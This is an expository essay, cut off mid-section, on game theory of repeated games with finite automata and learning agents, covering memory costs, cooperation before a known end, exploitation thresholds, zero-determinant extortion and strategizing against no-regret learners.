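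Two grim-trigger machines playing each other pass this test. Any simpler machine has one state, and it must always cooperate to do as well against grim trigger. The other player would then gain by defecting, so a player who foresees this keeps the second state. Every Rubinstein and Abreu equilibrium is also lean, so Chen's test rules out none of them and only adds others.

It also allows unequal splits again, at least if the punishment state does not count towards complexity. In the pattern that gives 2.5 and 0.5, the second player always cooperates but must still track whose turn it is, because otherwise the first could defect every time. Chen proves that the machines that play this pattern are in lean equilibrium, and the same proof covers any split in which one player always cooperates and both get more than their punishment level.

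The weak point in Chen's argument is the assumption that simplifying a machine has consequences. If the other player cannot inspect the machine, it can discover that the punishment state is gone only by defecting. A player who expects no such test can safely drop the state, and Rubinstein's argument applies again. Chen's assumption suits players who can inspect each other's strategies or who expect an occasional defection.

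### Selection instead of foresight

Machines can become simpler without any reasoning if they meet in pairs and the types that do well spread while others die out. Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, ask which populations can resist a small group of mutants. They find that a population can do so when all its members use tat for tit, the two-state machine that opens with a defection. More generally, only outcomes with the highest total payoff are stable in this sense. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means cooperation in almost every round.

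This result depends on when complexity enters the comparison. *In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) illustrates this with a three-state machine that cooperates until the other player has defected twice, then defects for ever. A two-state mutant starts by defecting and switches to permanent cooperation as soon as the other player cooperates. Against the three-state machine, it earns the same average payoff as the original does, with one state fewer. But when two mutants meet, they defect for ever. Binmore and Samuelson first compare average payoffs across all meetings and use complexity only to break ties, so the mutant fails. Under the standard definition of evolutionary stability, having one state fewer counts in every meeting, so the mutant spreads because, while mutants are rare, they almost always meet the original machine.

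Volij proves that under the standard definition only the one-state machine that always defects is stable. In any population with larger machines, a mutant can spread by chance if it makes the same moves as everyone else but ignores the other player, because it does as well as the rest. Permanent defection does better against this mutant and uses fewer states. Volij also considers a population in which players repeatedly sample what others did and choose a best reply to it. If machine size is limited, everyone ends up defecting.

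Giving complexity an actual cost, rather than using it only to break ties, does not settle which outcome to expect. Volij reports a 1996 result of Cooper's in which a small positive cost allows nearly any average payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Cooper attributed this range to the cost, but Volij attributes it to a weaker test of stability, which tolerates mutants that do equally well, and argues that this test gives the same range when complexity only breaks ties.

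### What states cost people

All these models assume that players find states costly. To measure this cost in people, Oprea (2020) paid 275 participants, mostly undergraduates, to carry out the 14 rules in *What Makes a Rule Complex?* Under a typical rule, they typed one letter until a specified other letter appeared on the screen, then switched. Each rule ran for twenty randomly drawn letters, and participants earned money only if they made no mistakes.

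They then chose between a trivial rule that paid $2 and one of the 14 rules, which would pay a random amount between $2 and $6. They stated the lowest payment they would accept for the harder rule, and the amount above $2 measured its cost to them.

| Rule | States | Average cost | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 2 | $0.69 | 15 |
| Same structure as tit for tat | 2 | $1.00 | 57 |
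| Switch after three defections, return after one cooperation | 4 | $1.23 | 49 |
| Four states that all do different work | 4 | $1.73 | 74 |

Adding a state raised the cost by about $0.24 on average, or 20 per cent, when the rest of the rule's structure stayed the same. Adding a transition, which makes a person watch more closely for what happens next, raised the cost by about half as much. A final state that the rule never leaves lowered the cost by about as much as removing a state. The rule with three defections was relatively cheap because participants could count to three instead of treating each step as a separate state. More than nine-tenths of participants would pay something to avoid complexity. Practice with a rule lowered its cost.

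These figures support the idea that states are costly, but they do not measure the cost of keeping a state that is never entered. They also understate the cost of grim trigger in a cooperative relationship. Each letter in the experiment had an even chance of being the trigger, so participants reached the final state after two letters on average and could then stop watching. A player whose partner keeps cooperating has to watch for defection in every round.

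The experiment also casts doubt on whether people discard states they don't need. One rule was described with four states, although two would have produced the same behaviour. Participants valued it at $1.79, compared with $1.00 for the two-state version. Rubinstein's players would have reduced it to two states. People may therefore keep a redundant punishment longer than his model predicts, though participants did use the redundant states in this rule.

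The burden of remembering is large enough to change what people choose. In Banovetz and Oprea (2023), *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, participants repeatedly chose between options with uncertain rewards, and the best procedure required them to keep track of past events. Most used simpler procedures, which often earned less. When a computer tracked the events for them, they switched to the best procedure.

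In *Strategic complexity and cooperation*, Jones (2014) tested the effect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. In one version, the action that counted as cooperating depended on the current state of the game, which made cooperative strategies more complex. Participants became less likely to use them and more likely to choose a simpler selfish strategy. Cooperation also fell when the action that counted as defecting depended on the state. That change makes punishment harder to carry out, so a strategy that relies on the threat of punishment becomes more complex even if nobody defects. Participants with higher standardized test scores were more likely to cooperate.

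Jones's result fits the general prediction that costly memory reduces cooperation, but the mechanism may be different. In Rubinstein's model, players first drop the punishment and only then stop cooperating. Jones's participants may defect from the start if they find cooperation too complicated.

### What states cost software

Complex rules may have drawbacks even for programs, which do not find them tiresome. Chen writes that complex strategies may cost more to run and maintain, fail more often and take more effort to learn. Theorists have also included such drawbacks in models of computer programs. In one model that Chen describes, by Lance Fortnow and Rahul Santhanam, a program's payoff shrinks the longer it takes to compute its move.

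Training is another possible cost. Hernández and Solan compare a machine to an employee whose employer pays for each situation the training covers. For learning algorithms, the number of estimates can grow quickly with memory. In the fifteen-price market, a Q-learning seller has 3,375 estimates to learn if it recalls one round and 759,375 if it recalls two.

Such costs discourage large memories, but they don't necessarily lead an agent to drop its punishments. The Q-learning seller has the same table whether its strategy punishes price cuts or ignores them. Hernández and Solan mention a cost of this kind, in which adding memory is costly but giving it up saves nothing, as in an organization that cannot shrink. Two grim-trigger machines are then back in equilibrium, because neither player saves anything by dropping the punishment state or gains by adding more memory.

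Rubinstein's argument therefore applies to a software agent only if the agent would save something by no longer responding to a defection that never happens. An agent that checks for defections in every round may save on computing charges by stopping. If the agent's memory has a fixed size and its owner has already paid for it, the counts that treat memory as free are the better guide.

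## Allowing for a known end date

The strategies so far were for games that never end or end at an unpredictable time. If both players know which round is the last, the memory threshold reverses, and cooperation becomes easier to sustain when the players have too little memory to count the rounds. A player who can count them can defect in the last round without being punished.

### Unravelling from the last round

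Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma above for exactly n rounds and add up their payoffs. In round n there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Since both will defect in round n whatever happens before it, neither has anything to lose by defecting in round n − 1. The same reasoning applies to round n − 2, and so on back to round 1. This argument is called backward induction. Both players therefore defect in every round and get 0, when each could have had 2n by cooperating throughout.

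Backward induction assumes that players reason correctly after every possible history, but Nash equilibrium alone leads to the same outcome. If a pair of strategies ever cooperates, there is a last round in which a player might cooperate. That player could gain 1 by defecting in that round and every later one. It would lose nothing afterwards, because it was going to get 0 in the later rounds anyway. So no pair of strategies that ever cooperates is in equilibrium. Neyman notes that the result holds even if the players can communicate or base their moves on correlated signals.

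### Counting to the last round

The deviation that starts the unravelling is to cooperate for n − 1 rounds and defect in the last. Against grim trigger it earns 2n + 1, one point more than cooperating throughout, but a machine needs n states to play it. As with finely adjusted unequal splits, a machine facing steady cooperation must use its own states to count. If it entered the same state twice in the first n − 1 rounds, it would repeat that loop forever and never reach the state that defects. It therefore needs n − 1 different states that cooperate and one that defects.

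If a machine with k states ever defects against a steady cooperator, it must do so by round k. If k is less than n, grim trigger then has at least one round left to punish it. For example, a machine that defects in round n − 1 gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in the next. So if both players have at least two states but fewer than n, two grim-trigger machines are in equilibrium and cooperate in every round, including the last. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the same range and credits the result to Neyman.

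The upper end of the range depends slightly on the payoffs. In the earlier example where defecting gains 5, two rounds of punishment do not deter it, so the equilibrium would not hold with n − 2 states.

The later steps of the unravelling take less memory than the first. The best reply to a player who defects in round n is to defect in round n − 1, which takes n − 1 states, and the best reply to that takes n − 2. If both players have enough memory for the first step, they have enough for all of them.

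If only one player can count to n, the unravelling stops after one step. That player cooperates until the last round and then defects, for a total of 2n + 1. The other uses grim trigger and gets 2n − 3, the most it can get with n − 2 states or fewer. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes a similar equilibrium in which only one player is penalised for using memory. That player uses tit for tat, because one extra point in the last round may not be worth the memory needed to count. In a game of a hundred rounds, gaining that point would take 98 more states. This equilibrium holds only if there is no penalty for tit for tat's own two states. If there is, the player can save a state by always cooperating, and Rubinstein's objection applies again.

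### Keeping larger machines busy

A player with n or more states can count the rounds, but may need those states for something else. Neyman used this idea in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). He proved that for every positive whole number k, there is a length n₀ such that the following holds in any game of n ≥ n₀ rounds. If the limits on both players' machines lie between n^(1/k) and n^k states, some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within 1/k of what mutual cooperation pays. If a million rounds is long enough for k = 3, the limits could be anywhere from 100 to 10¹⁸ states, and each player would average at least 1⅔ in such an equilibrium, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation.

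The players in this equilibrium choose their machines at random. Once both have n states, they could not cooperate without this randomness, because a player who can foresee all its opponent's moves doesn't need to respond to them. It can follow a fixed list of n moves, using one state for each, and defect in what would otherwise have been the last cooperative round.

Yannakakis and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On complexity as bounded rationality (extended abstract)*, sharpened Neyman's result. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois' *Rationality and Complexity* set out the equilibrium in their proof:

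1. In the first d rounds, each player plays a random sequence of d moves, called its business card.
2. In the next d rounds, the players even out their scores. Without this step they would choose cards full of defections, which earn more.
3. The players cooperate for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Each player shows that it remembers both cards by playing d moves that depend on the two together. It might cooperate wherever the cards match and defect wherever they differ. The players then return to step 3.

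Any departure leads to permanent defection.

Suppose the game has 1,000 rounds, a card has ten moves, and steps 3 and 4 together take 100 rounds. There are 1,024 possible cards. A machine has to remember the other player's card throughout the loop, so it needs 100 states for each card, or 102,400 in all, plus those for the opening. That is about a hundred times as many as it would need to count to 1,000, but they are all in use, so none are free for counting.

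To defect only in the last round against one particular card, the machine needs about 1,000 states for that card instead of 100, so it must give up the states for about nine other cards. The player gains one point if the machine meets the chosen card, which happens once in 1,024 games. Nine times as often, the machine meets a card it no longer has states for, fails the first test and loses nearly 900 rounds of cooperation. This trade-off deters the players from counting rounds, though a full proof must also rule out subtler ways of saving states.

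The tests reduce the players' average payoff only slightly. The players still cooperate in 90 of every 100 rounds and in about half of the other ten, so their payoff after the opening averages about 1.9 per round.

### Where cooperation ends

Larger machines need longer cards to occupy their states. Each extra move doubles the number of possible cards, so the length needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For machines with n^k states, a card of about k log₂ n moves is enough, a negligible part of a long game. For machines with 2^(n/10) states, the card would take up about a tenth of the game, and evening out the scores would take about another tenth. At around 2^n states, the card would leave no time to cooperate.

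Neyman's *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998) extends the theorem from the prisoner's dilemma to all two-player games. As n grows, the equilibrium payoffs approach the whole set that the folk theorem allows in an endless game, provided that both limits are at least n and at least one is subexponential. A limit is subexponential if its logarithm, divided by n, approaches zero as n grows. A limit of 2^√n states meets this condition, but 2^(n/100) does not. If the other player's limit is much larger, that player's machine may be able to exploit the smaller one. *Codification schemes and finite automata* (2008) used coding theory to improve Neyman's bounds on machine size.

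Players can't sustain cooperation in equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma if both have enough states. Neyman shows that every game has a constant c such that, if each player may use at least e^(cn) states in a game of n rounds, the equilibria are the same as with no limit on states. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect in every round.

Yannakakis and Papadimitriou give explicit figures for the prisoner's dilemma. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, reports them for a version in which mutual cooperation pays 3. If at least one player has fewer than 2^(cn) states, where

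c = ε / (12(1 + ε)),

and n is large enough, then some equilibrium gives each player an average of more than 3 − ε. If both players have at least 2^(n−1) states, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round.

To guarantee an average payoff within 0.1 of full cooperation, the smaller machine must have fewer than 2^(n/132) states, or about 6 × 10²² in a game of 10,000 rounds. The guaranteed average falls to 2 with a limit of 2^(n/24), and to 1 with a limit of 2^(n/18). An average of 1 equals the payoff for mutual defection in the table Yue and Mengrui use to present the result in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*. The two theorems therefore leave open what happens when both players have between 2^(n/18) and 2^(n−1) states.

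### A game of a hundred rounds

Counting to the last of a hundred rounds takes 100 states. A separate state for each sequence of moves the other player might have made would be enough for any strategy. Over the first 99 rounds there are 2⁹⁹ − 1 such sequences, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Many of them can share a state, because there are fewer possible plans for the last few rounds than sequences leading up to them. With six rounds left, for example, there are 2⁶³ possible plans but 2⁹⁴ possible sequences. Merging the sequences that lead to the same plan reduces the total to about 2⁹⁴ states, or 2 × 10²⁸.

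| States available to each player | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only defection, because neither player can punish |
| 2 to 99 | Cooperation in all 100 rounds, using grim trigger |
| 100 to about 2 × 10²⁸ | Only defection if players don't randomize; unsettled if they do |
| More than about 2 × 10²⁸ | Only defection |

The theorems guarantee nothing for the third row, because they hold only for large n. With k = 2, Neyman's range for a hundred rounds would run from 10 states to 10,000, but the theorem as stated does not specify whether a hundred rounds is enough. The explicit bound is weaker here than the simple counting argument, which covers machines of up to 99 states. For ε = 0.1 the bound is 2^(100/132), which is fewer than two states, and even for ε = 1 it is only 18. For ε = 0.1, it covers larger machines than the counting argument only in games of about 1,380 rounds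 or more.

Cooperation may still be possible in the third row. With cards of five moves and a loop of thirty rounds, a machine would need 960 states for the loop and somewhat more for the opening. The players would go through the loop three times and average about 1.75 per round. Anyone relying on this arrangement would have to check directly that no machine of the permitted size does better against it.

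Even these large numbers of states fit in very little computer memory. Seven bits can distinguish 128 states, which is enough to count to 100. A complete record of the other player's first 99 moves has 2⁹⁹ possible values but takes only 99 bits, or about 12 bytes. An agent that can consult a full transcript of the game therefore has all the memory any strategy requires. If both players have such a transcript, are self-interested, and know the end date, the theory predicts that both will always defect.

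Agents that see only the most recent rounds differ because they can lose track of how many rounds have passed. A player that recalls ten rounds can distinguish more than a million possible histories, but after ten rounds of mutual cooperation, its record stays the same for as long as both players keep cooperating, so it can't tell round 11 from round 100. To cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect, it would have to recall all 99. For this purpose, a limit on recall can be much more restrictive than the number of possible histories suggests.

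### Other machines

The result extends to games in which one player uses an automaton and the other a perceptron, a simple neural network that adds up weighted inputs and acts on whether the total passes a threshold. Each type of machine can carry out some strategies that the other can't. Cooperation in almost every round is still an equilibrium if the game is long enough and the machines are simple enough, though the automaton can have more states than there are rounds. Two perceptrons can also cooperate in most rounds if their complexity is low enough. Limiting complexity therefore supports cooperation for both types of machine, but a limit counted in states does not carry over to perceptrons.

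Access to a clock matters much more than the type of machine. Neyman mentions automata whose rules depend on the date as a variant worth studying. If a player's move can depend on the round number as well as on its state, any machine can switch to defection in round n without using another state, and it always gains by doing so. Once both players defect in round n, each gains by also defecting in round n − 1, again without using another state. Backward induction then works for machines of every size. Business cards don't prevent this, because a machine whose states are all in use can still base its move on the round number.

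An agent might get the round number from its instructions, a timestamp or a count of log entries. We therefore can't tell whether it can identify the last round from the number of states it has for remembering its opponent's behaviour. If only one of two agents has a clock, the unravelling stops after one step, as it does when only one player can count to n.

### Other reasons to cooperate before a known end

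*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticizes the automata results because cooperation usually depends on "exhausting" the machine with a pattern that takes all its computing power to follow. The criticism applies to the business cards, but it doesn't apply to two grim triggers with fewer than n states, which leave most of their memory unused. Players who want to cooperate have little reason to begin with a long exchange of random moves, and an agent that did so would be easy to recognize.

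People also cooperate in games with a known last round, even though they can easily count to it. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) explains this by players' uncertainty about one another's options, motives or behaviour. Suppose a player in a game of n rounds thinks its opponent will use grim trigger to the end with probability p and will otherwise always defect. If the player cooperates until the last round, or until the opponent defects, it gets 2n + 1 against grim trigger and −1 against permanent defection. If it defects from the start, it gets 3 and 0 respectively. Cooperating is better if p is above 1/(2n − 1), which is about 0.5 per cent for a hundred rounds. An opponent who is not committed to grim trigger then has a reason to behave as though it were.

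A player may also think that defecting in the last round isn't worth the trouble, since it adds only one point to a total of 200. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) suggests treating such reluctance as a cost of switching strategies. If that cost is more than one point, two players already using grim trigger would keep cooperating to the end, however much memory they had. Cooperation up to a known last round is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't count that far.

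## Working out how much memory exploitation takes

An agent may need about 2ⁿ states to predict an opponent that has n states. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an agent with a much smaller memory advantage gains almost nothing in the long run. In other games, an agent can exploit a partner with far more memory if it makes accepting a poor deal the partner's best option.

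### How large the advantage must be

In matching pennies, suppose the player with the larger machine wins a point when the coins match. Each player picks its machine at random before the game, and the machines then play forever with no further randomness. The value of the game is the average payoff a player can guarantee by randomizing well, which is 0 for a single round.

Suppose the smaller machine has n states and the larger has Q(n). Ben-Porath proves that if ln Q(n)/n approaches zero as n grows, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round. Every polynomial Q(n) meets this condition, including n² and n¹⁰⁰.

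The smaller player can protect itself by tossing a coin n times before the game and repeating that sequence forever, which takes n states. The larger machine starts each repetition in one of its Q(n) states, and each starting state gives one fixed method of guessing the n tosses. If the smaller machine has a thousand states and the larger a million, the chance that a given method guesses at least 60 per cent of the thousand tosses correctly is at most e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. The chance that any of the million methods does so is therefore at most about 0.2 per cent, so the larger machine will almost never average more than 0.2 points a round.

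A million states can hold only 20 bits of information about a sequence that contains 1,000. Hellman and Peretz (2020), in *A Survey on Entropy and Economic Behaviour*, give a result of Neyman's that turns this comparison into a limit on the larger player's payoff. In matching pennies, the largest share of rounds w that it can win against a repeated random sequence satisfies

1 − H(w) = log₂ Q(n) / n,

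where H(w) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability w.

| States of the larger machine (the smaller has 1,000) | Most rounds it can win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 58% |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 68% |
| 2⁵⁰⁰ | 89% |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 100% |

An exponential advantage is enough because it lets the larger machine identify its opponent. Ben-Porath's construction lists every machine the opponent might be using. It plays the best reply to one of them until a prediction fails, which rules that machine out, then moves on to another that fits the play so far. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) places the threshold for predicting a k-state opponent in every game at about aᵏ states, where a is the number of actions available to whichever player has fewer. In matching pennies, the threshold is about 2ᵏ states, but there is no sudden jump there, since a machine with 1.999ᵏ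 states already wins nearly every round.

These results are for large machines. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) gives bounds for small ones in matching pennies, which it calls odds and evens. By Makarov's argument, a player needs at least 990 states to win all but finitely many rounds against every ten-state machine. His construction uses about 900 million, and Ben-Porath's would use about 10²⁵. Makarov's uses fewer because the larger machine only has to predict its opponent's moves while the opponent keeps losing, which doesn't require identifying the opponent completely.

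For software, these numbers are again less forbidding than they sound, since 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states fit in 125 bytes of memory.

### Predicting a two-state machine

A two-state opponent in matching pennies can have any of 128 designs, but while it keeps losing, it can play only six sequences: all heads, all tails, the two that alternate, and the two that change after the first round and then stay the same. A predictor can try these in turn, moving to the next whenever it loses a round. The following order works if the predictor returns to the top after the last line.

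| Guess | States |
|---|---|
| Heads every round | 1 |
| Heads and tails alternately, starting with heads | 2 |
| Tails every round | 1 |
| Tails once, then heads | 2 |
| Heads once, then tails | 2 |
| Tails and heads alternately, starting with tails | 2 |
| Heads and tails alternately, starting with heads | 2 |

Checking all the designs shows that this twelve-state machine loses at most seven rounds to any two-state opponent and wins the rest. One such opponent starts with heads, keeps its coin after a win and switches after a loss.

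| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | H | T | T | T | H | H | H | T | H | H | H | T |
| Predictor | H | H | H | T | T | T | H | T | T | T | H | T |

The predictor loses six of the first ten rounds and wins every round after that. It has to try one alternating sequence twice, because the opponent was showing the wrong coin when the predictor first tried it. From round 11, the opponent behaves exactly like a machine that alternates regardless of what happens. The predictor never learns which of the two it is playing, but it doesn't need to in order to keep winning.

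Larger opponents can get out of sync with the guesses in more ways. Makarov therefore repeats each guess many times in a random order, and proves that some order works against every opponent.

### Limited recall and unlimited opponents

The threshold for recall has the same form. Ehud Lehrer proved in 1988 that a player who recalls more rounds than its opponent gains nothing in the limit if the logarithm of its recall is negligible compared with the opponent's recall. *The strategic value of recall* (Peretz, 2012) gives an explicit formula for the value. In matching pennies, the formula implies that the longer recall is worth almost nothing until it reaches about 2ᵏ rounds, where k is the shorter recall, and that beyond this point the player with the longer recall wins almost every round. If the pattern holds at small sizes, exploiting an opponent that recalls ten rounds takes a recall of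 about a thousand. A player that looks only at its own last ten moves must start repeating itself within 1,024 rounds, and an opponent that remembers a whole cycle can predict its next move.

Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, call the two-player case well understood. The two-player results don't carry over directly to three players, because two of them may act together against the third.

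Even an opponent with unlimited memory needs many rounds to fully exploit a player with m states. *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) shows that the opponent's advantage becomes complete once the number of rounds is much larger than m log m, which is also the order of the entropy that the smaller player can produce. For ten states, that entropy was at most about 76 bits. In matching pennies, a toss that the opponent can't predict at all uses one bit and wins half a round on average, and a biased toss wins no more per bit. A ten-state player can therefore expect to win at most about 38 rounds, however long the game lasts. Neyman and Okada point out that the minimax theorem applies to this game, so one randomized strategy guarantees the opponent this limit against every ten-state machine, and the opponent doesn't need to know how the player chose its machine.

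Slowly growing memory is enough to prevent exploitation. In Neyman and Okada (2009), *Growth of strategy sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall*, a player's recall increases during the game. If recall in round t is at least a certain constant times log t, the player can secure the value of a single round even against an opponent that remembers everything. With a smaller constant, the player can secure no more than if the opponent foresaw every move.

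The memory needed depends heavily on whether the opponent can observe play. *Playing off-line games with bounded rationality* (Renault, Scarsini and Tomala, 2007) studies players who each commit to a repeating sequence and can't react to the other's moves. Suppose one player chooses its sequence knowing the other's, but is limited to a period of at most ten rounds. In matching pennies, the other player can still win 5 of every 11 rounds with a sequence of length 11, and half of all rounds with one of length 16. A few extra states are therefore enough for defence here, although they are useless for attack in Ben-Porath's setting.

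A player that can toss a fresh coin in every round needs no memory for defence, because it can secure the value of matching pennies with a single state. Neyman calls the theory of zero-sum games with such machines trivial. The thresholds above therefore apply to agents that behave deterministically once the game has begun, and have little bearing on a program that uses a good random number generator.

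In games that aren't zero-sum, being predictable can lower a player's punishment level. Neyman and Spencer show that once the larger machine passes the threshold, the others' threats against the player with the smaller machine become as severe as if they could see that player's next move. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the punishment level is 0 with or without prediction, so an agent that wants more than an equal share has to get it another way.

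### When the ability to respond is a weakness

Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet (1989) showed how the weaker player can do this in *Bounded versus Unbounded Rationality*. One player is limited to a finite automaton and the other has no limit. They assume the automaton is connected, meaning the opponent can lead it from any state to any other. This rules out grim trigger and lets the unlimited player experiment without doing permanent damage. The unlimited player's dominant strategy is then to learn how the automaton works and play the best reply to it. The weaker player can foresee this, so it picks the automaton whose best reply gives it the highest payoff.

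In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, three states are enough:

1. In "demand", the machine defects until the other player cooperates, then moves to "share".
2. In "share", it cooperates. If the other player cooperates too, it returns to "demand". If the other defects, it moves to "fine".
3. In "fine", it defects until the other player cooperates, then returns to "demand".

A partner that always cooperates alternates between −1 and 2, for an average of 0.5. If it defects in "share", it gets 3 but then gets −1 twice before it can do so again, for an average of a third of a point. If it always defects, it gets 0. The best reply to the machine is to always cooperate, and even a partner with unlimited memory can't average more than 0.5. The machine then averages 2.5.

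The partner would do better if it were known to be unable to adapt. For example, a player who could only use tit for tat would give the three-state machine's owner a reason to choose a more cooperative machine. The argument therefore depends on who can commit, and it fails if the stronger player can credibly refuse to adapt or if the weaker player doesn't expect it to adapt. It also fails in zero-sum games, where Gilboa and Samet prove that the unlimited player can limit any such automaton to the payoff it would get if its opponent foresaw its moves.

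### Extortion with one round of memory

A partner that replies badly to the three-state machine can still upset the split. William Press and Freeman Dyson (2012) found strategies that let one player fix the relation between both players' payoffs, whatever the other player does. In their paper, *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*, players remember only the previous round and cooperate with a probability that depends on its outcome.

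Suppose a player wants its long-run average payoff to be three times its opponent's. For each outcome of a round, it subtracts three times the opponent's payoff from its own, divides by 10, and adds 1 if it has just cooperated. Dividing by 10 keeps the results between 0 and 1, so they can serve as probabilities.

| Last round (player, opponent) | Own payoff − 3 × opponent's | Divided by 10 | Probability of cooperating next |
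|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Only the player cooperated | −1 − 9 = −10 | −1 | 0 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is the change in the player's probability of cooperating from one round to the next. Over a long game these changes must average to zero, because the player's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. The average of "own payoff minus three times the opponent's" must therefore be zero too, so the player's average payoff is three times its opponent's.

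This is easier to see in this particular game because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. The strategy in the table cooperates 60 per cent of the time after the opponent cooperates and never after it defects. If the opponent cooperates in a share y of the rounds, the player cooperates in 0.6y of them. The player then averages 3y − 0.6y = 2.4y and the opponent 1.8y − y = 0.8y. If the opponent always cooperates, it gets 0.8 and the player gets 2.4. If it cooperates half the time, it gets 0.4 and the player gets 1.2, and if it always defects, both get 0.

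The player can demand more. To get χ times the opponent's payoff, it should cooperate with probability (3 + χ)/(1 + 3χ) after the opponent cooperates. When χ is 10, this probability is about 0.42, and against an opponent that always cooperates, the player gets 2.58 and the opponent gets 0.26.

Press and Dyson also prove that a longer memory doesn't help the opponent. For any opponent with a longer memory, another that remembers only one round could cooperate exactly as often after each of the four possible outcomes. Since the extortionate player reacts only to the last round, both opponents would produce the same long-run mix of outcomes and the same payoffs.

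*Can I Afford to Remember Less Than You?* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, sums this up by saying that having more memory than one's opponent "doesn't offer a strategic edge". That is right if the opponent's strategy is fixed and known. But in Ben-Porath's setting, the player with more states doesn't know which machine it faces and needs the extra states to find out. The 2025 paper also describes conditions under which a player can remember less than its opponent and still play optimally. For example, the best reply to the extortionate strategy is to cooperate every time, which takes no memory.

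### How extortion fares

An opponent that simply adjusts towards higher payoffs will give in and learn to cooperate all the time, because each extra round of cooperation raises its payoff by 0.8 on average. Press and Dyson add that an opponent who understands what is happening can refuse. For each round of cooperation it withholds, it loses 0.8 and the extortioner loses 2.4, which makes the situation resemble an ultimatum.

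Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski (2014), in *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, matched people with computer programs. The extortionate programs outscored each of their human opponents but earned less than generous programs, because participants refused to cooperate fully with the extortionate ones.

Extortion also does badly against itself. If two players each cooperate only 60 per cent as often as the other, both end up defecting forever. The same happens when an extortioner meets tit for tat. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze (2013) found in *Evolutionary Instability of Zero-Determinant Strategies Demonstrates That Winning Is Not Everything* that this makes extortion unstable in an evolving population. As extortioners spread, they mostly meet one another and score near 0, so their ability to outscore opponents gains them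 little.

A generous version does better. It always cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and 40 per cent of the time after it defects. Compared with full cooperation, the generous player loses three times as much as its opponent, but two such players settle on full cooperation and get 2 each. In *From Extortion to Generosity, Evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found that strategies of this kind prevail in large populations.

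Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found, however, that extortioners persist in very small populations. They also do well when two separate populations play each other, and the population that evolves more slowly benefits. This fits Gilboa and Samet's argument, since the faster population has to adapt to the slower one. The evolutionary objections are much weaker for an agent whose strategy is fixed and whose partners keep learning.

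### Exploiting an opponent that is still learning

Many learning algorithms guarantee "no regret", meaning that the learner's long-run average payoff is at least what it would have earned by playing its best single action throughout against the same opponent moves. In a zero-sum game this fully protects the learner, because its average payoff can't stay below the game's value. Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan (2019) studied games that aren't zero-sum in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners*.

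They show that a player facing such a learner can always get about as much as it would by announcing a mix of actions in advance and having the learner respond to it. The player only has to keep playing that mix until the learner adjusts. In a market, this can lead to high prices without any threat. Against some learners the player can do even better, as in this game, where the player's payoffs are listed first.

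| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The player wants the combination of Down and Right. If it announced a mix, the learner would choose Right only if the player used Up at least half the time, because otherwise Middle would be better. The player would then average at most 0.

Now suppose the learner always chooses the action that would have earned it the most in total so far, which is roughly what many standard algorithms do. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the player uses Up for the first 500 and Down for the rest. After the first half, Left has a total of 50, Middle −500 and Right 0. Left's total falls below Right's after about 50 rounds of Down, and Middle's takes the whole second half to return to 0. The learner therefore chooses Right for about 450 rounds, and the player earns 2 in each of them, which averages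 about 0.9 a round over the whole game.

The learner has no regret, since it earned 0 and no single action would have earned more. But if it had played Middle whenever it played Right, it would have gained 450. Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner also avoids this kind of regret, called swap regret, the player can get no more from it than from announcing a mix.

The plan takes little memory. The player needs a clock, or 501 states to count to the switch, and it doesn't have to record any of the learner's moves. But it must know the learner's payoffs to tell when Left and Middle will take the lead, and it must know when the game ends, because after round 1,000 the learner would turn to Middle and the player would lose 2 points a round. It must also know how the learner weighs the past, because this plan exploits the learner's longer memory. A learner that looked only at the last ten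 rounds would turn to Middle about six rounds after the switch, and the player would lose nearly 1,000 points over the second half.

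## How much memory an observer needs against secret coordination

Two players who secretly correlate their moves can harm a third more than two unconnected opponents could, if the third has too little memory to detect the correlation. In a simple game, the best known guarantee against most of this harm requires the third player to remember about two hundred times as many rounds as the other two. If the other two can use encryption, no amount of memory is enough.

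### A game with three coins

Bavly and Peretz use a three-person version of matching pennies as their example. Each player shows heads or tails. The third player loses a point if all three coins match and nothing otherwise. Suppose the other two want the third player to lose as often as possible.

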